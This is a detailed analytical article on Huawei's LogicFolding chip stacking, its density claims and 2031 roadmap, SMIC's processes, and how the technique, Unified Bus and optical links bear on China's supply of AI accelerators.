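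The footprint method, which counts both layers, can also be applied to other companies' stacked chips. Ahmad and Wagner applied it to the MI450X, an AMD AI accelerator that puts N2 dies on top of a base made on N3P, a version of N3. They got 460.2 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with 295 million for Huawei in 2031. Both figures are Bohr densities, so the MI450X figure should be compared with Huawei's 295 million rather than its 400 million.

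The comparison is slightly unfair to Huawei. Ahmad and Wagner call the AMD figure theoretical, and it seems to be the sum of the two processes' densities, as if logic filled both layers. AMD uses the lower dies of its earlier MI350X for cache and I/O, and the MI450X's base is probably similar. Huawei's figures already include such losses. The Kirin 9050 Pro reaches about 85% of the sum for N+3 and N+2. If the MI450X also reached 85%, its density would be about 391 million, still a third more than Huawei's target for five years later.

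AMD's example weakens the case that stacking will close Huawei's gap with TSMC. KOCPC reports that analysts expect the leading chipmakers to extend their advantage if they stack chips made with their own best processes. "Equivalent to 1.4nm" therefore compares Huawei's future stacked chips with other companies' single-layer chips.

### When is the 400 million due?

Huawei has publicly promised 1.4nm-equivalent density by 2031, and reports of the keynote give the same year. He Tingbo's May paper gives two different timeframes. Near the end, she writes that density is rising towards more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) by 2031. In the section on LogicFolding, she expects it to rise "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035.

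The July revision kept the looser wording. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the revision still gives the period as 2026 to 2035. The roadmap KOCPC published two days after the revision lists more than 400 million in 2031.

The two are compatible if density passes 400 million in 2031 and keeps rising. But Huawei could also reach that density four years late without contradicting the passage that gives the longer period, which would put it seven years behind TSMC's planned A14 instead of three.

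The roadmap also schedules most of the density increase for the final year. From 238 million in 2026, density rises only 4 to 6% a year, to 252, 266, 277 and then 292 million in 2030. It then jumps by at least 37% in 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner think would require a third layer, some use of EUV or much more aggressive shrinking with DUV.

At the keynote, Huawei called this last step a "revolutionary doubling upgrade", according to Gizmochina. Doubling the 2030 figure would give 584 million, far above the target of 400 million. Even compared with the Kirin 9050 Pro, the target is an increase of only 68%. Huawei may expect to go well past 400 million, or "doubling" may refer to something else, such as the number of layers.

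### What equal density does not bring

For most of the industry's history, a denser process also had faster and more efficient transistors, so a node name indicated all three. Stacking can increase density without improving speed or efficiency. For example, putting one N+3 transistor on top of another doesn't make it switch faster.

Designers have to trade density for speed even within a single process. A transistor in these processes has one or more fins, and each additional fin lets it drive more current but makes the cell taller. By Kurnal's figures, N3's densest cells have 215 million transistors per square millimetre and its high-performance cells have 157 million. TSMC also offers two kinds of cell on N6, so designers can put the stronger ones on critical paths. Ahmad and Wagner found only one kind in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor, even in the fastest core. They suggest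 this is because SMIC has fewer customers to justify a second kind and Chinese design tools are more limited.

This complicates the comparison with N3 a little. A fast core built from N3's high-performance cells would have a lower density than the Kirin 9050 Pro's 175 million because its designer would have given up density for speed. Huawei's engineers do not have that choice if SMIC still offers only one kind of cell.

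Folding can save energy in the wires and allow a lower voltage, but it doesn't change the transistors' own capacitance. Newer processes improve the transistors themselves. According to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026), TSMC promises that A14 designs using its Boost Cells will deliver 14% more performance or use 23% less power than designs on N2P, an improved version of N2. N2P is already several generations ahead of N+3. Huawei could match A14's density in 2031 without any of these improvements to its transistors.

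Equal density does not mean equal cost either. Shrinking transistors makes each one cheaper unless the price of a wafer rises as much as the density. But in the earlier cost example, folding made each transistor about 30% more expensive, even with equal yields. Density measured by footprint doesn't reflect this, because it leaves out the extra silicon Huawei has to pay for.

### Huawei's case for counting by footprint

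He Tingbo has a serious argument for her method, at least for phones. In a phone, she writes, one chip is the whole system. A server designer who needs more computing power can add processors, but a phone has room and power for only one. When space is that limited, it makes sense to count transistors per unit of the chip's footprint.

Huawei's own comparison to a duplex apartment fits this view, because a duplex puts more rooms on the same land without making them smaller.

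Footprint density also reflects an effect on speed that density per layer does not. The distance to the next gate slows a signal, and stacking puts more gates within reach. A circle with a radius of 100µm has room for about 4.9 million transistors at 155 million per square millimetre and 7.5 million at 238 million, and the additional ones are only micrometres further away. This helps only where there are enough bonds between the layers to reach them, but it makes footprint density a natural measure for a company whose stated goal is shorter delays.

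There is a precedent in flash memory, whose makers stack hundreds of layers of cells and quote the bits per square millimetre of the whole stack. Buyers accept this. Flash makers build those layers together on one wafer, so higher density usually also makes the memory cheaper. But Huawei needs another processed wafer for each layer of logic, so increasing density can also increase cost.

The space saved in a phone is modest. TechSoda suggests that the smaller core could make room for a bigger battery, but the whole chip's footprint shrank by only about 20 square millimetres, a square less than 4.5mm on a side. Even that space may not be usable, because the Kirin 9030's memory chips sit in a package on top of the processor, and they still need their own area if Huawei kept this arrangement.

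The fairer comparison is with the flat chip Huawei would otherwise have had to make. At the old density, the new chip's circuits would cover about 185 square millimetres instead of 121. Folding therefore saved about 64 square millimetres, most of which Huawei used for additional circuits.

A phone maker with access to TSMC can fit more transistors into the same space without folding. Kurnal lists 29.1 billion transistors for MediaTek's Dimensity 9400, a flat chip from 2024 of about 126 square millimetres. Huawei's density, footprint and 68% utilisation imply about 20 billion for the Kirin 9050 Pro. The true number could be several billion higher, because memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does, but it would probably still be below MediaTek's.

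## What has to be achieved between now and 2031?

Huawei plans steady progress until 2030, followed by a large jump in 2031. To reach its target, it needs finer bonds between the layers, faster processor cores, either a denser process or a third layer of silicon, and software that can design across several wafers at once.

The table shows Huawei's plan. The clock speeds for years up to 2029 come from He Tingbo's May paper, and Ahmad and Wagner give the 2031 figure from a Huawei roadmap. Density is in millions of transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's formula, which divides the total transistors in all layers by the area of one footprint.

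| Year | Top clock speed | Density | Bonding pitch | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.1GHz | 238 | 1.5µm | On sale |
| 2027 | 3.39GHz | 252 | 1µm | In testing |
| 2028 | 3.71GHz | 266 | Not given | In design |
| 2029 | 4GHz | 277 | 720nm | In design |
| 2030 | Not given | 292 | Not given | Planned |
| 2031 | About 5GHz | Over 400 | Not given | Planned |

Huawei would need samples of the 2031 chip by about spring 2030 if it follows the same schedule as for its 2027 Kirin. He Tingbo already listed the 2027 Kirin as working silicon in May 2026, about 16 months before phones with it are likely to go on sale.

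The 2027 chip seems to be on track. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reported that testing had begun. At a briefing in Shanghai on 13 October 2026, Huawei's Xu Songyu said that the chip was "in our hands" and that the results matched expectations, according to National Business Daily. That suggests the chip works, but Xu gave no speeds, temperatures or yields.

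### Finer bonds

Huawei has shown more progress on bonding than on the other advances it needs. TrendForce reports that Huawei's 2027 test chips have bonds 1µm apart and more than 100 million connections, and that the company plans to reduce the spacing to 720nm and exceed 200 million connections within three years. These numbers are plausible, since a full grid on a die the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro's would have about 121 million bonds at 1µm and 233 million at 720nm.

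Bonds spaced 720nm apart would be as close together as the chip's top wires are today, giving the gear ratio of 1 that Huawei wants. Each would have about 14 gates beneath it in one layer, down from 60 now. Xu expects critical paths to become much shorter at that ratio, according to 快科技.

The wafers will also have to line up more accurately. In July, the Economic Observer reported that Huawei was aiming for a pitch below 1µm with an alignment error of up to 0.5µm. If pads are half as wide as their pitch, a 0.5µm error at a 1µm pitch means that facing pads miss each other completely. At a 1.5µm pitch, the same error leaves a third of each pad's width in contact. To keep that much contact, the wafers would have to align to within 0.33µm at a 1µm pitch and 0.24µm at 720nm. A temperature difference of one degree between the wafers shifts their edges by more than either limit, so Huawei would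 have to keep the difference well under a degree.

Before the Kirin 9050 Pro went on sale, Futurum said the claimed 1.5µm pitch would be significant if it held up at scale. B. W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told TechSoda that the Chinese equipment makers Naura and Piotech can supply bonding tools for that pitch. Huawei will need more precise machines to reach a 720nm pitch.

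### Faster clocks

Huawei wants its fastest core to gain 8 to 9% in clock speed each year until 2029. The core would then have to gain about 12% a year to reach 5GHz by 2031.

Folding alone may not be enough to reach 5GHz. A signal now has 323 picoseconds to get from one register to the next. It would have 250 at 4GHz and 200 at 5GHz. Suppose that wires cause a third of the delay on today's slowest path. If Huawei removed all of the wire delay, the gates would still take 215 picoseconds, which limits the clock to about 4.6GHz. To reach 5GHz, Huawei would also need faster transistors, a higher voltage or fewer gates between registers. Intel put fewer gates between registers in the Pentium 4. This raises the clock speed, but each instruction then passes through more steps, so performance rises by less than the clock speed does.

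Tian Feng, the Chinese institute head who commented on the heat paper, told Shanghai Securities News that folding benefits the graphics and AI blocks more than the processor core, because those blocks can divide their work among more circuits.

Power also limits clock speed. With the same circuits and voltage, a core draws 29% more dynamic power at 4GHz than at 3.1GHz. He Tingbo expects Kirin chips to more than double their efficiency in typical use within three to five years. Huawei could meet both the speed and efficiency targets because a phone rarely runs at top speed, but it can't use the same reduction in circuit delay for both at once.

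TechSoda says the 2028 and 2029 chips are in the final stages of design verification, which seems early for a chip three years from sale. Ahmad and Wagner place everything after 2027 in design, simulation or early research, and treat the clock speeds as targets. Even if Huawei meets those targets, its 2029 chip will have a lower clock speed than Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, which reached 4.6GHz in 2025.

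### SMIC's next processes

SMIC can still make its transistors denser without EUV, through the hypothetical N+4 and N+5 processes that Ahmad and Wagner describe.

For N+4, SMIC would mainly make its standard cells shorter, with four signal wires between the power rails instead of five. The transistors also have to fit into the shorter cell, so SMIC could halve the gap between n-type and p-type transistors, as Intel did for Intel 4 and TSMC for N3. Cell height would fall to 198nm. The drawbacks are extra quadruple patterning and less room for designers to connect the transistors inside each cell.

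Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in a chip due in late 2028. That date is reasonable because SMIC took two years to get from N+2 to N+3, and Ahmad and Wagner think the step to N+4 will take longer.

N+5 would be a bigger change, because SMIC would move the power wiring and the contacts that feed the transistors to the back of the wafer. With fewer wires on the front, cells could shrink to 170nm, and the finest wires could even be slightly further apart than on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner expect the result to be about as dense as the high-performance cells of Intel's 18A, but much more expensive because of the extra steps on the back.

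N+5 might also be awkward to fold. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, power enters from below and reaches the upper die through the bonds on its front. The back of the upper die faces away from the power supply, so power would need another route to reach wiring there. N+5 would suit the lower die better, but Huawei currently uses the older process for that die.

Ahmad and Wagner give Bohr densities of 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre for N+4 and 163.6 million for N+5. Huawei's formula gives 187 million and 222 million for the same dimensions.

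### From 292 to 400

Until 2030, Huawei needs little improvement in SMIC's processes. Two full layers of N+3 would have a density of 310, so Huawei could reach its 2030 target of 292 by filling both layers to 94%. Epoch AI suggests that density rises so slowly because Huawei will spend those years spreading more of the chip over two layers. Huawei could also put N+4 on top of N+3. The Kirin 9050 Pro achieves about 85% of the density its two processes would allow, and the same percentage for N+4 on N+3 would give 291.

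The 2031 target is much harder. Two layers of N+3 cannot reach it, so Ahmad and Wagner expect a third layer, some EUV, or much finer DUV patterning. The table uses Huawei's formula to compare the options that don't need EUV.

| Layers | Density if completely filled | Density at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Two of N+4 | 374 | 318 |
| Two of N+5 | 444 | 377 |
| Three of N+3 | 465 | 395 |
| Two of N+3, one of N+4 | 497 | 422 |

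With two layers, Huawei would need to use N+5 for both and fill them to 90%. With three, it could almost reach 400 using its current process, so a third layer looks like the most likely route. Epoch AI describes the 2031 chip in one place as two stacked 5nm-class dies, but says in another that the target requires three or more layers, which fits these numbers better.

Huawei has not said how many layers it plans for any year. According to National Business Daily, Xu said the number would depend on what each product needs.

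### Adding a third layer

A third layer is harder to connect than the second. The first two wafers meet face to face, but a third has to attach to the back of one of them, so its signals must pass through silicon in TSVs.

TSVs are much further apart than bonds. At 6µm, He Tingbo's upper limit, only a sixteenth as many TSVs fit in a given area as bonds spaced 1.5µm apart, or about one TSV for every 950 gates in a layer. That is enough to connect a cache or a complete block, but too few to divide many individual paths. Unless TSVs become much smaller, the third layer will probably add transistors without shortening many critical paths.

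Huawei plans two changes to make more layers practical. It wants TSVs to end at M6, about halfway up the wiring, instead of near the top. On the Kirin 9030, M6 wires are about 80nm apart, so a via 1.5µm wide would displace about 19 of them. Huawei also wants to bond at lower temperatures, because adding a third wafer means heating the first two again.

Epoch AI says stacking more than two layers is particularly difficult because it compounds problems with yield, heat and power supply. Epoch AI also notes that US export controls cover some of the tools for etching TSVs and filling them with metal, but not wafer bonders.

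### Could a Chinese EUV machine arrive in time?

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype and aimed to have a usable system by 2028. Notebookcheck reports that former ASML engineers helped build a machine that does not work yet but should by 2031. Epoch AI expects the effort to succeed only after 2030, which would limit SMIC to 5nm-class density until at least the end of the decade.

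Even a working EUV machine would take time to become useful. ASML delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, but TSMC did not begin volume production with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers may be faster, since they know that the method works and how ASML solved many of the problems. They would still need a light source and mirrors that perform reliably for months, and SMIC would have to develop a manufacturing process for the machine.

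An early EUV process might not raise density much either. TSMC's N5, which uses EUV, is about as dense as the N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could make without EUV. Two layers at that density would still fall short of 400. EUV would help SMIC more by simplifying its patterning.

If Huawei needs samples of its 2031 chip by spring 2030, Chinese EUV will probably arrive too late for that chip, but it could matter more for later ones.

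### Software for more than one wafer

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to decide where each gate goes, connect the gates and check the design before manufacture. Finer bonds make this harder, because engineers can no longer assign circuits to layers by hand. Twenty gates can be divided between two layers in more than a million ways, and a processor core has millions of gates. He Tingbo's July paper says that engineers will need advanced automated tools, according to ZeR0.

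Software for flat chips places each gate on a plane and then moves gates around to shorten the wires. If engineers assign the gates to layers beforehand, the software can improve each die separately, but it cannot move a gate to the other die, even when that would reduce signal delay the most. To get around this, researchers have shrunk every gate to half its area, used ordinary software to place all of them in one footprint, and then divided them between two layers. But this software does not account for where the bonds are or leave the necessary space around the TSVs.

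Timing is also harder to check. Some wafers have faster transistors than others, so engineers test a design with slow, typical and fast transistors. In a folded chip, the upper die may be slow while the lower one is fast, so the three cases become nine with two layers and 27 with three. Engineers have to repeat them all for different voltages and temperatures. The top wires of the two dies also face each other across the bond, which adds capacitance that software will leave out if it analyses one die at a time.

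Finally, the software has to check that the layout follows the factory's rules and matches the intended circuit. If one die uses N+3 and the other N+2, a single signal path has to satisfy two sets of rules.

He Tingbo wrote in May that Huawei had preliminary internal tools that gave useful results, and promised to publish details of the method within months. She called a complete set of tools for folded chips the most important investment of the next decade. Huawei has some experience to build on, since it designed its recent flat Kirin chips while US restrictions cut it off from the leading EDA suppliers.

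Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for arranging circuits across the layers of a folded chip. In early tests on open-source circuits, they reported 30% less total wire. That is close to the 25.5% that Jung, Lim and colleagues found for a folded server core, and more than the 20% Huawei reports for one of its typical cores. Huawei's lower figure is unsurprising, because a commercial phone chip has heat limits and power wiring that test circuits often leave out. Ahmad and Wagner point out that such a prototype is far from replacing the complete software of Synopsys or Cadence, the two largest EDA companies.

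Chinese suppliers may provide more of the missing chip-design software. Shanghai Securities News reported in July that people in the industry expect Huawei to gradually open its LogicFolding design rules so that Chinese EDA companies can adapt their tools.

According to TrendForce's account of He Tingbo's September paper, bonding pitch, wafer warpage, alignment and design software all need another three to five years of work, which should therefore be finished between late 2029 and late 2031. Huawei can use the results in its 2031 chip if the work takes three years, but if it takes five, they will come more than a year after the first samples are due.

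## Will LogicFolding increase China's supply of AI accelerators?

LogicFolding will not add to China's supply of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, before about 2030. TrendForce reports that Huawei plans to make the Ascend 990, due around 2030, its first Ascend accelerator with LogicFolding. Until then, Ascend chips will rely on more ordinary packaging, according to He's May paper. Huawei builds them from chiplets, smaller dies that share a package, placed side by side on a layer of fine wiring. Where it stacks dies, it uses tiny solder bumps or hybrid bonds at the usual, wider pitch.

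### The Ascend roadmap

David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, updated the roadmap in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. 财经网 published Huawei's account of the speech in *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). 王 reports that Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, gave reporters more details about supply. The table combines both chairmen's statements with the dates in He Tingbo's paper.

| Chip | Date | What Huawei says about it |
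|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | More than 1,000 large systems deployed |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | Mainly for running finished models; supply is limited |
| Ascend 950DT | In volume from late 2026 or early 2027 | Mainly for training |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | Twice the performance, three quarters early |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | Twice the performance, one quarter early |
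| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Computing power doubles again |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Computing power doubles again |
| Ascend 990 | About 2030 | First Ascend with LogicFolding |

李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*, credits the Tau Scaling Law with the early arrival of the 960, and Wang said that the 970 and 980 would build on it too. Under Huawei's timetable, none of these chips will use LogicFolding. Huawei uses τ for any saving of time, so a chip can build on the law without folded logic.

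The doublings will probably require more silicon in each accelerator. The 960DT performs 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion calculations per second) with 8-bit numbers, about twice as many as the 950. If the 970 and 980 each double their predecessor's speed, an accelerator in 2029 will be about eight times as fast as one in 2026. SMIC's hypothetical N+4 would fit only about 22% more transistors into the same area. Better circuit designs can make up some of the difference, but much of it will probably have to come from putting more silicon into each package. Each wafer would then yield fewer accelerators, though more powerful ones.

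### Why a larger die runs short of data

He Tingbo's reason for stacking AI chips differs from her reason for stacking phone chips. In an accelerator, the computing die sits in the middle of the package, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Data from the memory, signals from other chips and electric current all enter across the die's edge. For a square die of side N, computing power grows with the area, N², but the edge grows only with N, so each circuit receives less data as the die gets larger.

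Suppose each square millimetre of logic does 2.5 trillion operations per second, and each millimetre of chip edge brings in 50 gigabytes of data per second. These are illustrative round numbers and don't come from Huawei.

| Die | Operations per second | Data per second | Bytes per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20mm square, data through the edge | 1,000 trillion | 4 terabytes | 4 |
| 40mm square, data through the edge | 4,000 trillion | 8 terabytes | 2 |
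| 20mm square, two layers of logic, data through the edge | 2,000 trillion | 4 terabytes | 2 |
| 40mm square, data through the surface | 4,000 trillion | 16 terabytes | 4 |

Doubling the sides gives four times the computing power but only twice the data. A chip that was just busy enough would now spend half its time waiting on any task that needs 4 bytes per 1,000 operations. (A 40mm square is too large for a lithography machine to print in one piece, so it would really consist of several chiplets.)

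The third row shows that folding the logic makes this problem worse, because a second layer doubles the computing power while the edge stays the same length.

He Tingbo proposes solving this with a broader rearrangement that she calls 3D Folding. Memory would bond directly to the face of the logic, power would enter through the back, and optical links would move off the perimeter. All three could then use the whole surface, which grows with N² as the logic does. In the last row, each square millimetre of surface delivers 10 gigabytes per second, and the larger die gets as much data per operation as the small one.

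That rate does not require bonds as fine as Huawei's. AMD's 9µm pitch allows 12,000 connections per square millimetre. If a tenth of them each carried one gigabit per second, they would deliver 150 gigabytes per second, 15 times what the example needs. Most of the relief would therefore come from stacking memory on logic, which other companies can also do, rather than from dividing the logic.

The geometry is sound, but He Tingbo overstates it when she calls stacking inevitable, because more data could be moved across each millimetre of edge. If faster memory and denser wiring raised that amount from 50 to 100 gigabytes per second, the 40mm die would be back at 4 bytes per 1,000 operations without any stacking. Smaller dies also help, because they have more edge for each square millimetre of logic. Huawei gained 29% more by using smaller dies in the 950 than in the 910C, though the links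 between neighbouring dies use up some of that gain. Both remedies only postpone the problem, but the delay may be why Huawei can leave 3D Folding until 2030.

She expects "hardware integration" in AI systems to grow more than 100-fold by 2035, but doesn't define the unit. A 100-fold rise over nine years is about 67% a year, far below the tenfold yearly improvement she gives as the upper limit for AI under the Tau Scaling Law.

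### Unified Bus and the 500-fold claim

The techniques Huawei now applies to AI systems under the τ label mostly concern communication between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly have to exchange results.

In a typical cluster, data might travel over PCIe to the host computer, Nvidia's NVLink to nearby chips, and InfiniBand or Ethernet to another rack. Each time the data changes protocol, the system repackages it, copies it into a buffer and exchanges more signals to confirm the transfer. These conversions also use power and add points of failure, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's Unified Bus replaces all these protocols with one. A processor can read memory elsewhere in the system much as it reads its own, and hardware rather than software keeps copies of the data consistent.

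He Tingbo writes that this cuts the time to reach remote memory from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds, "a ~500× reduction". Futurum repeated the figure without its baseline, TCP/IP-class networking. TCP/IP, the internet's general-purpose protocol family, normally passes every message through the operating system. Nvidia's large systems don't depend on it for fast traffic between accelerators, so the comparison is of little use for judging Huawei's lead over its main rival.

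The number is also imprecise. A 500-fold reduction to 100 nanoseconds implies a starting point of 50 microseconds, but in the same passage she describes the gain as about two orders of magnitude, or 100-fold, which implies 10 microseconds.

Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, made a more useful comparison in September. He told reporters that converting from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least microseconds, while a packet on Unified Bus can pass between the same two parts of a network in perhaps 150 nanoseconds. He put the saving at a factor of ten or more. His claimed advantage over the links that Nvidia uses is therefore closer to 10 times than to 500, and it applies only to the conversion, not to the packet's whole journey.

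Even the 100 nanoseconds can only apply over short distances, because light needs about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of glass fibre. A round trip to a machine 10 metres away would take the full 100 nanoseconds, leaving no time for switches or for the memory itself. At 100 metres, the light alone would need a microsecond for the round trip. In 2025, Huawei gave a delay of 150 nanoseconds for each hop between devices, according to Fudzilla. The 1,024-chip Atlas 950 system that it exhibited in July 2026 had a stated round-trip time of 3 microseconds, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！* (董, 2026), which is 30 times the figure in the paper. The two figures may not measure the same operation, but 3 microseconds is a safer guide to a system that customers can buy, and it would still be about 17 times faster than 50 microseconds.

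For large transfers, bandwidth matters more than delay. Xu said that a chip in Nvidia's NVL72 system can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second within its rack but only 0.2 with other racks, whereas Unified Bus provides up to 0.8 between racks. If the delay were 2 microseconds on the Nvidia route and 0.15 on Huawei's, a one-kilobyte message would arrive about 13 times faster on Unified Bus. A 100-megabyte transfer would take about 125 microseconds instead of 502, so it would be only about four times faster, in line with the difference in bandwidth. Huawei has no advantage within the rack on these figures.

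### Light instead of copper

Hi-ONE is Huawei's optical link for these systems. According to He Tingbo, copper cables work well at 400 gigabits per second per chip, but at several terabits per second the signal fades within a short distance and the cables become too bulky to install. Hi-ONE turns the electrical signal into light about 5cm from the processor, whereas an ordinary design might send it through 100cm of copper. The link can then reach 100 metres.

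Optical links usually contain a processor that cleans up the signal but uses a lot of power. Huawei instead uses simpler analog circuits, which need less power but produce a worse signal, and its Unified Bus protocol tolerates the extra errors. This is a good example of what He Tingbo means by optimising several levels together.

Her paper gives a module's capacity as 8 terabits per second, while the version Huawei announced in September carries 7.2. Huawei will use it in the Ascend 960 supernode, a system of 4,096 accelerators that work as one computer. There, 5,500 Hi-ONE modules replace 48,000 conventional ones that carry 800 gigabits per second each. Both sets have a total capacity of about 39,000 terabits per second. (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 conventional modules, which matches that total less closely.)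 Huawei puts the power saving at more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator.

Other companies want to move the optics even closer, to within about 5mm of the chip. Xu said that Huawei's arrangement costs nearly 40% less, and that a broken optical module does not ruin the expensive processor beside it. The second advantage matters because Huawei is short of processors.

### More work from the same chips

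Better links between chips can have the same effect as more chips. According to Huawei, communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a large cluster of conventional servers. 李 reports Huawei's claim that Unified Bus raises utilisation, the share of theoretical computing power that goes into training, from 20% to 35% in a 100,000-chip cluster. At 35%, those chips do as much work as 175,000 chips at 20%.

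Huawei's reported 1.75-fold speedup is a bold claim, because it equals the gain from eliminating all communication in a cluster that spends 43% of its time on it. Some communication always remains, so either part of the gain must come from elsewhere or communication must have taken an unusually large share of the time to begin with. Huawei also cites a simulation in which 4,096-chip supernodes raise utilisation 2.75-fold over eight-chip servers. For faster communication alone to achieve that, the eight-chip servers would have to spend 64% of their time communicating.

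Even half the claimed improvement would be valuable, because it would require no additional wafers. Before 2030, Unified Bus and Hi-ONE can increase China's usable computing power far more than LogicFolding can.

### How many accelerators does Huawei make?

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it produces. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports Wang as saying that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, but he gave no breakdown. Xu said the company had shipped over 1,000 of the version with 384 Ascend 910Cs, so these systems contain at least 384,000 accelerators. 董 describes them as Ascend 950 systems, but Huawei's text refers to the 910C. That total covers all shipments to date rather than one year's production, and it leaves out accelerators sold in smaller servers.

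Demand is much greater. Tom's Hardware reports that the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, at its planned full size, needs 524,288 Ascend 950DT chips. That is 37% more accelerators than all those 910C supernodes use together. Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and considers about 200,000 accelerators a suitable size for a training cluster. If each laboratory wanted one such cluster, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million accelerators in total.

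Xu said that Huawei cannot meet demand within China and therefore has no plans for a broad expansion abroad. It supplies a few foreign customers in limited quantities. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to open its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China on 30 November, which would let them rent the chips without receiving any.

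### Wafers or memory?

An accelerator needs working logic dies, HBM and a package, and whichever is scarcest limits production. According to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, 15 Chinese AI chip companies compete for wafers from the same production lines at SMIC, with Huawei taking 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon taking 11%.

HBM could be just as scarce. The Ascend 960 supernode has up to one petabyte of it, or roughly 250 gigabytes per accelerator. A million such accelerators would need about 250 petabytes. Customers can't use a logic die without memory, so a shortage of HBM can stop production even when SMIC has spare wafers.

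When a reporter asked what was holding back Chinese capacity, Xu said the bottleneck was essentially the same as everywhere else: suppliers of memory and optical modules can charge very high prices because the world underestimated demand for AI. His answer is true but incomplete, because companies elsewhere can order logic wafers from TSMC, while Huawei has to share SMIC's lines and use an older process that yields fewer working dies of any given computing power.

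Wafers are therefore the best-documented limit, but they may not be the tightest. The limits can't be compared directly because there is no public yield for the Ascend 950 and no reliable public count of SMIC's advanced wafers or of the HBM available to Huawei.

### What folding does with a fixed number of wafers

If wafer supply limits production, folding helps much less than the density figures suggest. The table shows what 100 wafers would produce if bonding never failed and computing power rose in proportion to the silicon in each accelerator. The comparison starts from a flat accelerator with one 400mm² computing die and uses the rate of 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre from the earlier yield example.

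| Design | Working accelerators | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, one 400mm² die | 6,400 | 100% |
| Same circuits folded into two 200mm² layers | 6,900 | 107% |
| Second 400mm² layer, whole wafers bonded | 1,400 | 45% |
| Second 400mm² layer, tested dies bonded | 3,200 | 100% |

If Huawei folded the same circuits into half the footprint, the number of accelerators would hardly change. It would rise slightly because smaller dies waste less space at the edge of a round wafer. Each accelerator would benefit from shorter wires but have to shed its heat through half the area.

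But Huawei used folding in the Kirin 9050 Pro to add silicon. If it does the same with Ascend, it will make fewer accelerators, each more powerful. If it also bonds whole wafers together, as it did for the Kirin, the number of accelerators will fall by 78% and China's total computing power by more than half. Huawei would therefore have a strong reason to join only tested dies, even at a coarser bonding pitch. Total computing power would then stay the same, and any net gain would have to come from shorter wires.

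If SMIC cut its defect rate to 0.05 per square centimetre, 82% of 400mm² dies would work, and bonding whole wafers would lose only about 18% of the total computing power instead of 55%. SMIC has until about 2030 to improve, so today's yields may be a poor guide to the Ascend 990's.

The result changes if the supply of HBM limits production. Suppose Huawei has memory for 100,000 accelerators and more wafers than it needs. A second layer of logic would let it put more computing power beside each stack of memory. Training would benefit most, since it does many calculations with each piece of data. Generating a chatbot's answers would benefit less, because the chip often has to read much of the model from memory for each new word, and a second layer of logic does not speed up the reading. Huawei could fill the second layer with cache instead, so that the chip accesses HBM less often.

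In the meantime, LogicFolding may slightly reduce the supply of AI chips. Huawei has to divide its share of SMIC's capacity between phones and accelerators, and a folded phone chip is made from two wafers instead of one. In the earlier example, a million folded Kirins take about 3,300 more wafers than a million flat ones. At the same defect rate, those extra wafers could instead yield about 210,000 working dies of 400mm². But most of them probably use the older N+2 process, so they reduce Ascend production only if Ascend chips could be made on N+2 wafers or if SMIC could run N+3 on the same machines.

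### A second company with SMIC's processes

More factories would increase supply more directly than folding. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, a chipmaker in the Hua Hong group, because the Chinese government told it to. SMIC is unlikely to have chosen on its own to license its most advanced processes to a domestic competitor.

The licence could spare Hua Hong years of development. Hua Hong might also help Huawei without making any Ascend chips, by freeing capacity at SMIC. Companies other than Huawei use 57% of SMIC's advanced capacity. If Hua Hong took on half of their orders and Huawei got the freed capacity, Huawei's share would rise from 43% to about 71%, giving it two-thirds more wafers. Ahmad and Wagner name Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, as possible beneficiaries of the technology's spread.

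Even with a licence, Hua Hong still needs lithography, etching and inspection equipment for a process that patterns its finest layers several times. If it buys tools that SMIC would otherwise have bought, China gets a second producer but few additional wafers. Hua Hong would probably also start with a lower yield, because instructions cannot fully replace experience with its own machines.

### Who expects the shortage to end?

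The most optimistic forecasts are about market share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to almost completely displace Nvidia's and AMD's, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining most. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expects those two to dominate, and attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. Xu said that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend has already overtaken Nvidia in China.

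Even if these forecasts are all right, China may not have enough accelerators. The domestic share can reach 90% because Chinese companies make more chips or because foreign companies sell fewer. For example, if China's supply is 500,000 domestic and 500,000 foreign accelerators, and the foreign supply falls to 55,000, the domestic share rises from 50% to 90% while the total drops by almost half.

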